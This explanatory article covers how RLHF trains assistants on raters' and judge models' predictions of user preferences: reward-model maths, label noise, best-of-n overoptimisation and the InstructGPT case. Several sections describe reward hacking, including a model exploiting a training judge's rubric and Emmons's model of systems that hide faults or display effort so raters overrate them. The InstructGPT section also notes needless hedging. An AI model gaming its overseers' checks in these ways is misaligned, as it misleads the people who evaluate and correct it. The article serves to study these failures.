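# Training AI on an Overseer's Predictions of What Users Prefer

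## Whose judgement trains an AI system

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on judgements about which of several answers is best. The judges are mostly paid workers, or language models that do the same job, rather than the people who will use the assistant. Training converts the judgements into a score and then changes the assistant so that its answers score higher. If the judges misread what users want, the assistant learns to make the same mistake.

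Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan three days in Rome for her mother and herself, and it can give either of two answers. Plan A has eleven sights, an hourly timetable and 24 kilometres of walking. Plan B has six sights, 9 kilometres of walking and free afternoons. She prefers plan B because her mother tires easily, which she did not think to mention. A worker comparing the plans for a training set picks plan A because he likes to see as much as he can when he travels. The company requires answers to warn readers when ticket prices may be out of date. Neither plan does, so neither is better under that rule. The same pair of answers therefore gets three different verdicts, though nobody has been careless. Such differences are ordinary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose.

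The woman is the *user*, the person whom the system serves and whose preferences are being judged. The worker is an *overseer*, which means anyone or anything other than the user that supplies judgements for training. A human overseer is called a *rater*, and a language model in the same role is called a *judge model*. The user's judgement is a *first-party label*, and an overseer's is a *third-party label*. A *predicted preference* is an overseer's estimate of what the user would choose, regardless of what the overseer would choose.

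In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed an early design with no overseer, in which the user gives the feedback. They assumed that a machine could learn the user's intentions accurately enough, on the intuition that learning other people's intentions is easy enough that most humans can do it. They considered only one system serving one user, and did not address whose preferences a system should follow when users differ.

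Commercial assistants have millions of users, but their developers buy most of the judgements used in training. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method of that name. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. Developers also collect some labels from users on answers to their own prompts, for instance when ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) identifies a lack of quality control as the weakness of these labels, and proposes filtering them with a statistical model that infers how attentive each user was. Lambert also mentions the worry that people who label answers to their own prompts will reward sycophancy, meaning flattery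 and agreement at the expense of truth, which is an argument for having someone else judge the answers. He writes that it is unknown how much of the data behind the latest models comes from humans and how much from models acting as judges.

### From comparisons to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the main method for turning these judgements into behaviour. Developers need it where they cannot test whether an answer is right, as they can with a sum. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant kinds of training feedback in such domains are rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, and comparisons between answers.

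The process begins when the system produces two or more answers to the same prompt and an overseer marks the better one. Much of the method's appeal is that judging answers is easier than writing them. The preferred answer may still be wrong, because the overseer only compares it with the alternatives. Some interfaces let the rater record how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. In the Roman case, the record is "A over B", without the rater's reasons.

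The developer then fits a *reward model*, a model that gives a score to any answer, including answers that no overseer has seen. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on the method, rewrites each strength as the exponential of a score r, so that the score can be any number, positive or negative:

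P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of one point gives 73 per cent and a gap of two points gives 88 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(winner over loser) over all comparisons. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave the rater's choice a 73 per cent chance, and 1.31 if it gave that choice a 27 per cent chance.

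In this standard form, the score r depends only on the prompt and the answer, so a given answer gets the same score when two people with opposite tastes type the same request.

Next comes optimisation. The reward model's score now serves as the *reward signal*, the number that training pushes the system to increase. Writing π for the assistant's probabilities of giving each answer and π₀ for the probabilities it started with, the developer looks for the π that maximises

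average r − β × KL(π, π₀)

The KL term measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting point, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. Suppose 70 per cent of raters choose plan A over plan B, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85, and the untrained assistant gives each plan equally often. The best π multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β at 1, the trained assistant offers plan A 70 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, it offers plan A about 4,800 times as often as plan B, so it almost never offers the plan that 30 per cent of raters preferred.

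In the last step, deployment, the developer releases the assistant, and it answers people whom no rater has met. At no step did anyone have to ask the woman which plan she wanted. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. These methods still depend on whoever made the comparisons, so Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, extends almost all of his analysis of the rater's role to them.

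### What the overseer is answering

A rater told to pick the better plan may interpret "better" in different ways. He may report which plan he prefers. He may try to work out which plan this user would prefer, in which case her mention of her mother is evidence. Or he may judge which plan meets the developer's rules, in which case neither his preference nor hers matters.

Wording affects which of these questions raters answer. Coyne distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence or exercise authority, and contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" To answer the second question, raters must predict what most people would find offensive, but the woman in Rome may not be like most people.

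Much real wording is vaguer than either. Raters interpret even the word "helpful" differently, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One rater takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. A rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" might pick the fuller timetable every time. Repeating the test would not expose the problem, because he would consistently judge a quality that the developer did not mean to measure.

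OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared personal preferences with company rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to a series of prompts by their own preference. A language model ranked the same answers by OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time on average, and the disagreements clustered in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure probably overstates somewhat how closely the rules match people's preferences, because the ranking model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges likely influenced how it interpreted the rules. The prompts were also synthetic rather than sent by users, so neither ranking measures what a user wanted from an answer.

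### Which of the user's preferences

If the rater does try to predict the woman's preference, the answer depends on when she is asked. Reading the two plans at home, she picks plan B. In Rome her mother turns out to be fitter than she feared, and by the second afternoon both of them wish they had taken plan A. Months later, after thinking about what the trip was for, she may decide that plan B's slower pace was right after all. Her choice now, her choice after seeing the consequences and her choice on reflection are separate targets, and an overseer can predict one correctly and get another wrong. Most comparison data is meant to capture the choice now, but some methods collect feedback after the outcome, or after a simulation of it.

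Economists and psychologists distrusted the idea of one fixed preference long before RLHF. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's (1947) theorem that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain axioms, one of which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. He thinks essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling, shift with the framing of the question, and have several dimensions that the method reduces to one number. He also cites Amartya Sen's argument that a choice is not the same as a preference, and Albert Hirschman's that people have preferences about their preferences, as when a traveller wants to tick off eleven sights but wishes she didn't want to.

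Raters may not have a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Philip Converse's 1964 work on political surveys, in which many people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random replies. They looked for inconsistent raters in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers expect preferences to be stable where one answer is clearly better than the other, and see the problem in contested and value-laden judgements.

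### Value tradeoffs

A *value tradeoff* is how much of one good a person would give up for another, such as thoroughness for speed. The woman and the rater agree that more sights and less walking are better, but they differ in how far they would walk to see one more sight. Plan A offers five more sights than plan B for 15 more kilometres, so it suits someone who would walk more than three kilometres for each extra sight, and plan B suits someone who wouldn't.

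Her choice therefore shows only that her rate is below three. An overseer with the wrong rate can still be right about most pairs. If the overseer's rate is five and hers is one, they disagree only when each extra sight adds between one and five kilometres. At half a kilometre per sight both accept the longer plan, and at ten both refuse it. So an overseer can look accurate on easy pairs while misjudging the tradeoff that decides the hard ones.

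Tradeoffs in conversation are less clear-cut. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists neutrality against guidance, empathy against directness, and caution against helpfulness. To show how people weigh these tradeoffs, participants in OpenAI's study rated individual criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). These ratings give more information than just a choice of the best answer, though participants were still rating answers for a hypothetical user.

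### Measuring whether a prediction is right

The simplest measure of accuracy is the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the prediction matches the user's own label. With two possible answers, random guessing would match half the time. Always predicting the majority choice sets a higher baseline. If 80 per cent of travellers take the relaxed plan, an overseer who always says "relaxed" is right in 80 per cent of cases without knowing anything about the individual travellers.

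*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Let p be the observed agreement and c the agreement to expect if overseer and users made their choices independently, each at their usual rates:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The overseer who always says "relaxed" has a kappa of zero. One who says it 80 per cent of the time, and matches the users in 80 per cent of cases, has an expected chance agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and a kappa of about 0.38. If the overseer and the users had each split evenly between the plans, the same 80 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

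For ratings on a scale, researchers often report a *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. An overseer who gives every plan one star fewer than the user has a correlation of 1 and an agreement rate of zero. That constant error is harmless for training on comparisons, since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores.

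It also matters whether the overseer is predicting the preferences of one person or of a crowd. Hitzig and colleagues turned their participants' criteria into scores and tested them on new answers to 140 prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking for about 75 per cent of pairs. Averaging removes the differences between people, so a crowd's preferences are easier to predict than those of one person, such as the woman in Rome.

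Even a perfect overseer would not always agree with users' labels, because the labels are noisy. If the woman's clicks match her settled preference nine times in ten, an overseer who knew that preference exactly would agree with her clicks 90 per cent of the time. If she were asked the same questions again, her second answers would match her first only 82 per cent of the time.

All these calculations need a first-party label, and agreement among raters cannot replace it. A hundred raters who like full timetables will all choose plan A and all be wrong about her. Ordinary training data often lacks this label. Some prompts are synthetic and have no user behind them. In an early Anthropic interface, the rater held the conversation himself and then judged the answers, so he wrote the request but did not necessarily have a trip to plan. Lambert lists as an open question whether labels that people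 give at work carry over to end users at all.

Eight cases help show how accurately overseers predict what users prefer, and when those predictions can and cannot replace the user's own judgement as a reward signal. Most of the cases include first-party labels. They are the effect of prediction errors on training; InstructGPT, an OpenAI system whose raters guessed what customers wanted; strangers' predictions of other people's film ratings; search labels at Microsoft's Bing; language models that predict an individual's choices; relatives and strangers who choose for another person; users whose own ratings mislead; and AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rough predictions can be safe enough.

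## How errors in predicted preferences affect training

The first case is artificial, so that every user's preference is a known number. Each user has an ideal level of detail, w, between 0 (a one-line answer) and 1 (an exhaustive answer). An answer at level t is worth −(t − w)² to that user. An answer at the ideal level is therefore worth 0, while a user with an ideal of 0.4 loses 0.01 from an answer at 0.5 and 0.09 from an answer at 0.7. Overseers predict w, and the assistant answers at the level they predict.

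### Shared and independent error

A *shared error* is common to all the overseers, as when every rater expects users to want more detail than they do. An *independent error* differs from one overseer to the next, perhaps because one rater is tired and another misreads the request. Call the shared error b and the standard deviation of the independent errors s. If n overseers predict the same user's ideal and the developer averages their predictions, the expected loss is

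b² + s²/n

Averaging the predictions of n overseers shrinks the independent part of the error as n grows, because high and low guesses cancel, but the shared part does not change. If the shared error b is 0.2 and the spread s of the independent errors is 0.3, the loss is 0.13 for one overseer and 0.05 for nine, and it can't fall below 0.04. Going from nine overseers to ninety reduces the loss by only 0.009. The averages from two panels of ninety would nearly always be within 0.1 of each other, even though both would differ from the user's actual preference by about 0.2.

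The developer could instead give every user the average answer. If users' ideals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean squared error is then their variance, 0.04. Predicting individual preferences has no advantage in this case, because even an unlimited number of overseers would only match that error, and nine would do slightly worse. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the average answer would have an error of 0.09, and nine overseers would easily beat it. The developer needs some first-party labels to find the true average. If the same overseers estimated it, their shared error would raise the mean squared error in the first case from 0.04 to 0.08.

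Adding a constant to every score is harmless, as an example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates, but an error in the predicted ideal changes which answer scores highest. If that error is the same for every user, the developer can correct it by comparing a sample of predictions with first-party labels and subtracting the difference from every prediction.

### Projection

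*Projection* means using one's own preferences to estimate someone else's. Suppose a user's ideal is 0.2, the raters' own ideals average 0.6, and each rater predicts the midpoint between the user's ideal and his own. The average prediction is then 0.4 however many raters the developer asks, because averaging cancels the differences between raters but not their mean taste. On average, the same raters predict correctly for a user whose ideal is 0.6, and predict 0.8 for a user whose ideal is 1. Subtracting 0.2 from every prediction would correct the average prediction for the first user but make it worse for the other two.

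Agreement rates can make this error look small. Suppose the user prefers a level of detail of 0.2 and raters predict 0.4. Both compare the same pairs of answers, with levels of detail picked at random between 0 and 1. They disagree only when the midpoint of the two levels falls between 0.2 and 0.4, so they agree on 76 per cent of pairs. Training on the raters' labels still leads to an answer with a level of detail of 0.4.

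Projection does less damage when raters resemble users. If users' ideals also average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, halfway predictions give an average loss of 0.01 (ignoring independent error), against 0.04 for giving everyone the same answer. They become worse than giving everyone the users' average ideal only when the raters' mean is more than about 0.35 from the users' mean. A developer who knew that raters went exactly halfway could also undo the projection by doubling each prediction's distance from 0.6, but this would double the independent errors too and quadruple their contribution to the loss. How far people project has to be measured, and studies of people choosing for relatives and strangers provide some evidence that they do project.

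### Labels that are wrong at random

Comparisons record a winner rather than a level of detail, so a wrong prediction shows up as a flipped label. Suppose each label matches the user's own choice with probability p, whichever answer she prefers. If users prefer A to B in a share P of cases, the labels favour A in a share

(1 − p) + (2p − 1)P

Strangers predicting other people's film ratings were right about 62 per cent of the time. If an overseer predicts which of two answers each user prefers with the same accuracy, and 80 per cent of users prefer answer A, the labels favour A 57.2 per cent of the time. The errors shrink the gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores from 1.39 to 0.29, but A still ranks higher, as it would for any accuracy above 50 per cent.

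Prediction errors increase the amount of data needed, especially for close comparisons. If 55 per cent of users prefer A, the overseers' labels favour A only 51.2 per cent of the time, so the margin over an even split falls from 5 points to 1.2. The number of labels needed to detect a margin is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the smaller margin requires about 17 times as many. Getting a result two standard errors above 50 per cent takes about 400 labels from users or about 6,900 from overseers.

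Experiments with random flips are consistent with this. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), flipping labels did not affect the accuracy of reward models up to a threshold, though it changed how confident they were. A developer who knows the flip rate ε can also correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a training loss that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 0.5, the divisor is zero and the labels are pure noise. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 0.05 and 0.2, well below the 0.38 in the example. That range may be right for slips and disagreements among raters, but it may not account for careful raters who misjudge what a user wants.

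Someone also has to estimate the flip rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes the rate is known, and in practice tunes it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out labels. If those labels come from the same overseers, cross-validation cannot show how often the overseers mispredict what users prefer.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the errors have no pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests both random and patterned errors, using a small language model and Anthropic's public preference data. With standard direct preference optimisation, accuracy was 63.3 per cent on the original labels, 62.3 per cent with a tenth of the labels flipped at random, and 57.0 per cent with four tenths flipped. When the flips depended on the length of the answers, flipping a tenth reduced accuracy to 51.7 per cent, barely better than guessing.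 A variant of the method designed for noisy labels largely kept its accuracy at that level, but fell to 44.9 per cent when four tenths of the labels had length-dependent flips. This is one model and one dataset, and some of the results are noisy. Still, the difference between random and length-dependent errors is large, and raters who prefer longer answers than users do would make length-dependent errors.

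### Choosing the highest score

Errors can also do harm because training searches for answers that score well. In the simplest such search, *best-of-n*, the assistant writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Suppose that an answer's true value and the error in its score are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 100 answers then has a predicted score near 3.5 and a true value near 1.8. An answer can win by being good or by being overrated, and on average the winner owes half its score to each. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors:

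expected true value = score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Selecting by an error-free score would have yielded an answer worth 2.5. Averaging the scores of nine overseers with independent errors raises the result to about 2.4, but it would stay at 1.8 if all nine overrated the same answers.

Under these assumptions, searching through more answers keeps improving the chosen answer, even though its score overstates its true value by a growing amount. The highest-scoring of 10,000 answers, for example, has a score of 5.4 but a true value of 2.7.

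Heavy-tailed errors change that conclusion. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution; formally, its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. With such errors, the highest score in a very large pool almost always belongs to an answer with an extremely large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as a score threshold rises, the average true value of answers above it falls back to the average for unselected answers.

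The KL penalty, which keeps the trained assistant close to its starting point, does not always prevent this. If the assistant gives an answer that scores 1,000 once in every 1,000 replies, its average score rises by about 1. An answer that scores a million, given once in a million replies, adds the same amount and leaves almost every reply unchanged. If errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty for giving such answers shrinks towards zero as the scores become more extreme. If errors are light-tailed, the starting model is so unlikely to give such answers that the penalty stays large. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails, which suggests light-tailed errors. But their more reassuring results require errors to be independent of true value, and they doubt that real errors are.

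Best-of-n is less exposed than training with a KL penalty, at least for one class of heavy-tailed scores. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the winning score in that class grows only slowly with n, which rules out the most severe form of the problem. But a limit on the score does not guarantee that the answer is any good. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens to true value when it has an upper limit, as n grows:

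| Errors in the score | True value of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps improving |
| Laplace (a fatter tail than normal, but not heavy) | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the average |
| Normal, but largest for one kind of bad answer | Can end below the average |

The last row describes the worst failure, which can happen without heavy tails. If overseers score bad answers more erratically than good ones, bad answers get the widest spread of scores and eventually take the top places. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, a score that ranked up to 83 per cent of pairs correctly could still fail in this way.

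How soon it happens depends on the spreads. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) covers the case where correct answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp[(difference in average score)² / (2 × (difference in spread)²)]

If the averages differ by one point and the spreads differ by 0.5, the number of answers is about 7. If the spreads differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. So a reward model can look safe in a test with 100 answers per prompt and then fail when training searches through many more.

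Such failures seem to be rare in real data. Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with verifiable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than answers overall, and all six involved writing code. In three of those six, picking the highest-scoring answer did worse than picking at random even with only a few answers to choose from, and with 32 answers it lowered correctness by 8 to 17 percentage points. These results are reassuring about correctness, but no automatic test can check whether a plan for Rome suits a particular mother and daughter.

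### Experiments on reward-model overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* occurs when training keeps raising a score after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. Gao and colleagues first measured this carefully in 2022. Human labels were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised an assistant against the smaller models, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

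The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept going up. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting assistant, the gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the reward model. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers fitted it on searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it held for searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

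Normally distributed errors alone cannot produce the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Later work found the same curve elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, so skipping that step is no escape. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data helps. They trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

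√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL distance. Taken at face value, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by a factor of only 1.4. The trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when 33.6 per cent of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. That is close to the error rate in the 62 per cent example, but here the errors fell mostly on close calls and had no pattern that favoured one kind of answer.

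The problem also occurs with judge models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical questions, with a cheap judge model marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. The widening gap suggests that the model was learning to satisfy the training judge's marking in particular, since a judge that was only too generous would have kept a constant lead. For example, a tidy summary at the top of every answer satisfies "well-organized" whatever the content. Leaving out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step reduced the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the drop from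 the peak was 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5.

A system can exploit raters in the same way if they see only part of what it did. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast interview about a paper he co-wrote, Emmons compares such a system to a child told to clean the house who sweeps the dirt under the furniture. The parents overestimate how clean the house is, and trial and error favours behaviour that causes this overestimate. The child may also carry the broom through the living room so that his parents see him working, which wastes time and interrupts their television. Emmons and his co-authors prove that, in their model, a system that is optimal by the raters' estimates but not by their true preferences must do at least one of these two things.

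The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels as the assistant changes. This slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Fresh labels should help most with answers that the old reward model had never seen, and little with errors the overseers share, since the same overseers will misjudge the new answers too.

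In the gold-score experiments, the gold model supplied the training labels and was also the standard for judging outputs, so it stood in for both the overseer and the user. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup leaves out an additional source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between labels and what people really want. For an assistant trained on predicted preferences, the user's satisfaction could therefore peak well before the overseer's does.

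### One reward model for many users

A reward model can go wrong even if every label is right. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's inputs. The mother's tiredness in the Roman example is hidden context, and so is the identity of whoever made the comparison. In the level-of-detail case, a reward model that cannot distinguish between users leads to one answer for everybody, and any single answer has a loss of at least 0.04. Even if overseers predicted every user's ideal perfectly, the assistant would do no better than giving everyone the average answer.

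Training may not even find the answer that is best on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers each high-income student's satisfaction by 1 point and raises each low-income student's by 10, and 80 per cent of users are high-income. Showing it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but four in five comparisons favour omitting it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

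The researchers prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating another answer from the pool. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's values are spread around the average in the same way for every answer. The two rankings can differ when a few people care a great deal, because a comparison carries little information about how much someone cares.

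Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how this can favour an answer that nobody much wants. Three equally common types of user value summaries of different lengths as follows:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average, yet if users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, it beats each of the other lengths in 50.3 per cent of comparisons. Type A prefers long to medium by three points and so has a 95 per cent chance of choosing long, while a type that prefers medium by one point has a 73 per cent chance of choosing medium. Two mild preferences therefore outweigh one strong one, and an assistant that always gives the highest-scoring answer will write medium summaries.

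The Borda count also depends on which answers are in the pool. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third answer from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the ranking of the other two, though nobody's preferences have changed. The problem persists even with unlimited comparisons. Both groups of researchers prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons.

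Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction, because it reveals how much people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need this information. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. They tested it on Anthropic data in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without giving the reward model information about which criterion applied. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time. Scoring answers by the low end of their range cut this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

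That caution is sensible when one of the possible readings is dangerous, but it helps less with ordinary differences in taste. A wide range of scores for plan A would show the developer that travellers disagree about it, but the assistant would still have to ask the woman about her travelling companions.

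## InstructGPT and the raters who guessed what customers wanted

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, had learned to continue text, so it often answered a request with more text like it. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI then trained a version called InstructGPT to do what the prompt asked. OpenAI told its raters to work out what the customer who wrote each prompt had wanted, so their labels were, at least in principle, predictions of what customers preferred.

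### The raters and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text, rank answers and write sample answers to delicate prompts. The company looked for people who agreed with its researchers at least 75 per cent of the time when flagging and ranking. Most of those hired were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and about three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35.

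The prompts came mainly from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. For the first version, the contractors had to invent prompts, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. Customers had written 80 per cent of the 33,000 prompts that OpenAI later used to train the reward model. A rater ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one rater label each comparison.

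Raters could not see where a customer meant to use the answer. One example prompt in the paper just repeats the sentence "I like to play Call of Duty" four times. Raters skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and they marked the intent as unclear for 7.9 per cent of the test prompts. That figure leaves out any prompts they misread without realising it. At first OpenAI also asked raters whether each answer was potentially harmful, but it dropped the question because they had to speculate too much about how the answer would be used.

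In its guidance for the final evaluations, OpenAI defined help as following the user's intention, which included "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". Raters were not supposed to fill in facts the user had left out. If a user wanted a polite reply to an email, for example, a good answer would not invent a prior engagement. For borderline cases, however, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". In effect, it was asking them to project their own tastes onto the customer by imagining that they had the customer's task.

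The researchers, not the customers, also set the most important value tradeoff. During training, raters put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and the reward signal reflected that order. For the final evaluations, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, saying these were what they really cared about.

### What the raters preferred

Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks that called for answers based only on text in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3's.

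InstructGPT also beat two versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on public collections of academic language tasks, winning 78 and 79 per cent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues think this is partly because those collections are weighted towards tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18 per cent of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. So customers' prompts carried useful information about what they wanted, even though strangers judged the answers.

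The raters judged answers in the test as well as in training, so any error they shared would have shaped InstructGPT and then raised its score. Such errors probably explain little of the 85 per cent preference for InstructGPT. Any reader can see that somebody who asks for a story about a frog does not want three more requests for stories. The result is much weaker evidence that raters could choose correctly between two competent answers, a choice that matters more once a model reliably attempts the task.

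Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts and could misread what a customer meant. They describe the model as aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves. Customers had some influence through the prompts they sent, but they were also an unusual group, since OpenAI had admitted them from a waitlist that started with its own employees. Many of them were also building products for other people. A company might want an assistant that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

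One of InstructGPT's faults may come from the researchers themselves. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they encouraged such hedging by telling raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about uncertainty, which would make it a clear example of a shared error.

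### Why agreement between raters is not enough

The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high for such a complex task, and it is close to the 73 per cent agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. But the agreement rate gives little indication of how often the contractors were right about what customers wanted.

Suppose two raters each choose between the same two answers, and the customer has a definite preference. When the raters agree, either both match the customer or neither does. When they disagree, exactly one does, so their average accuracy on those comparisons is 50 per cent. The raters agree on 72.6 per cent of comparisons and disagree on 27.4 per cent. Their overall average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 13.7 per cent, if they are wrong every time they agree, to 86.3 per cent, if they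 are right every time they agree, which rules out near-perfect prediction.

OpenAI also hired a second group of raters who had not produced training data or taken a screening test. They agreed with one another slightly more often than the first group did, 77.3 per cent of the time, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups used in training.

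These results are evidence that InstructGPT had not merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. They do not rule out misreadings common to the whole workforce, because both sets of raters came from the same suppliers and judged requests that other people had written, and none of the checks used a customer's own choice. Microsoft's Bing, by contrast, could compare search labels with the judgements of the people who had searched.

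Choosing raters who agree with the researchers should make the raters agree more with each other, but it makes them better at predicting what customers prefer only if the researchers predict this well themselves. If the researchers like longer answers than customers do, the screening test selects raters with the same bias, and their agreement with each other can make that bias harder to notice.

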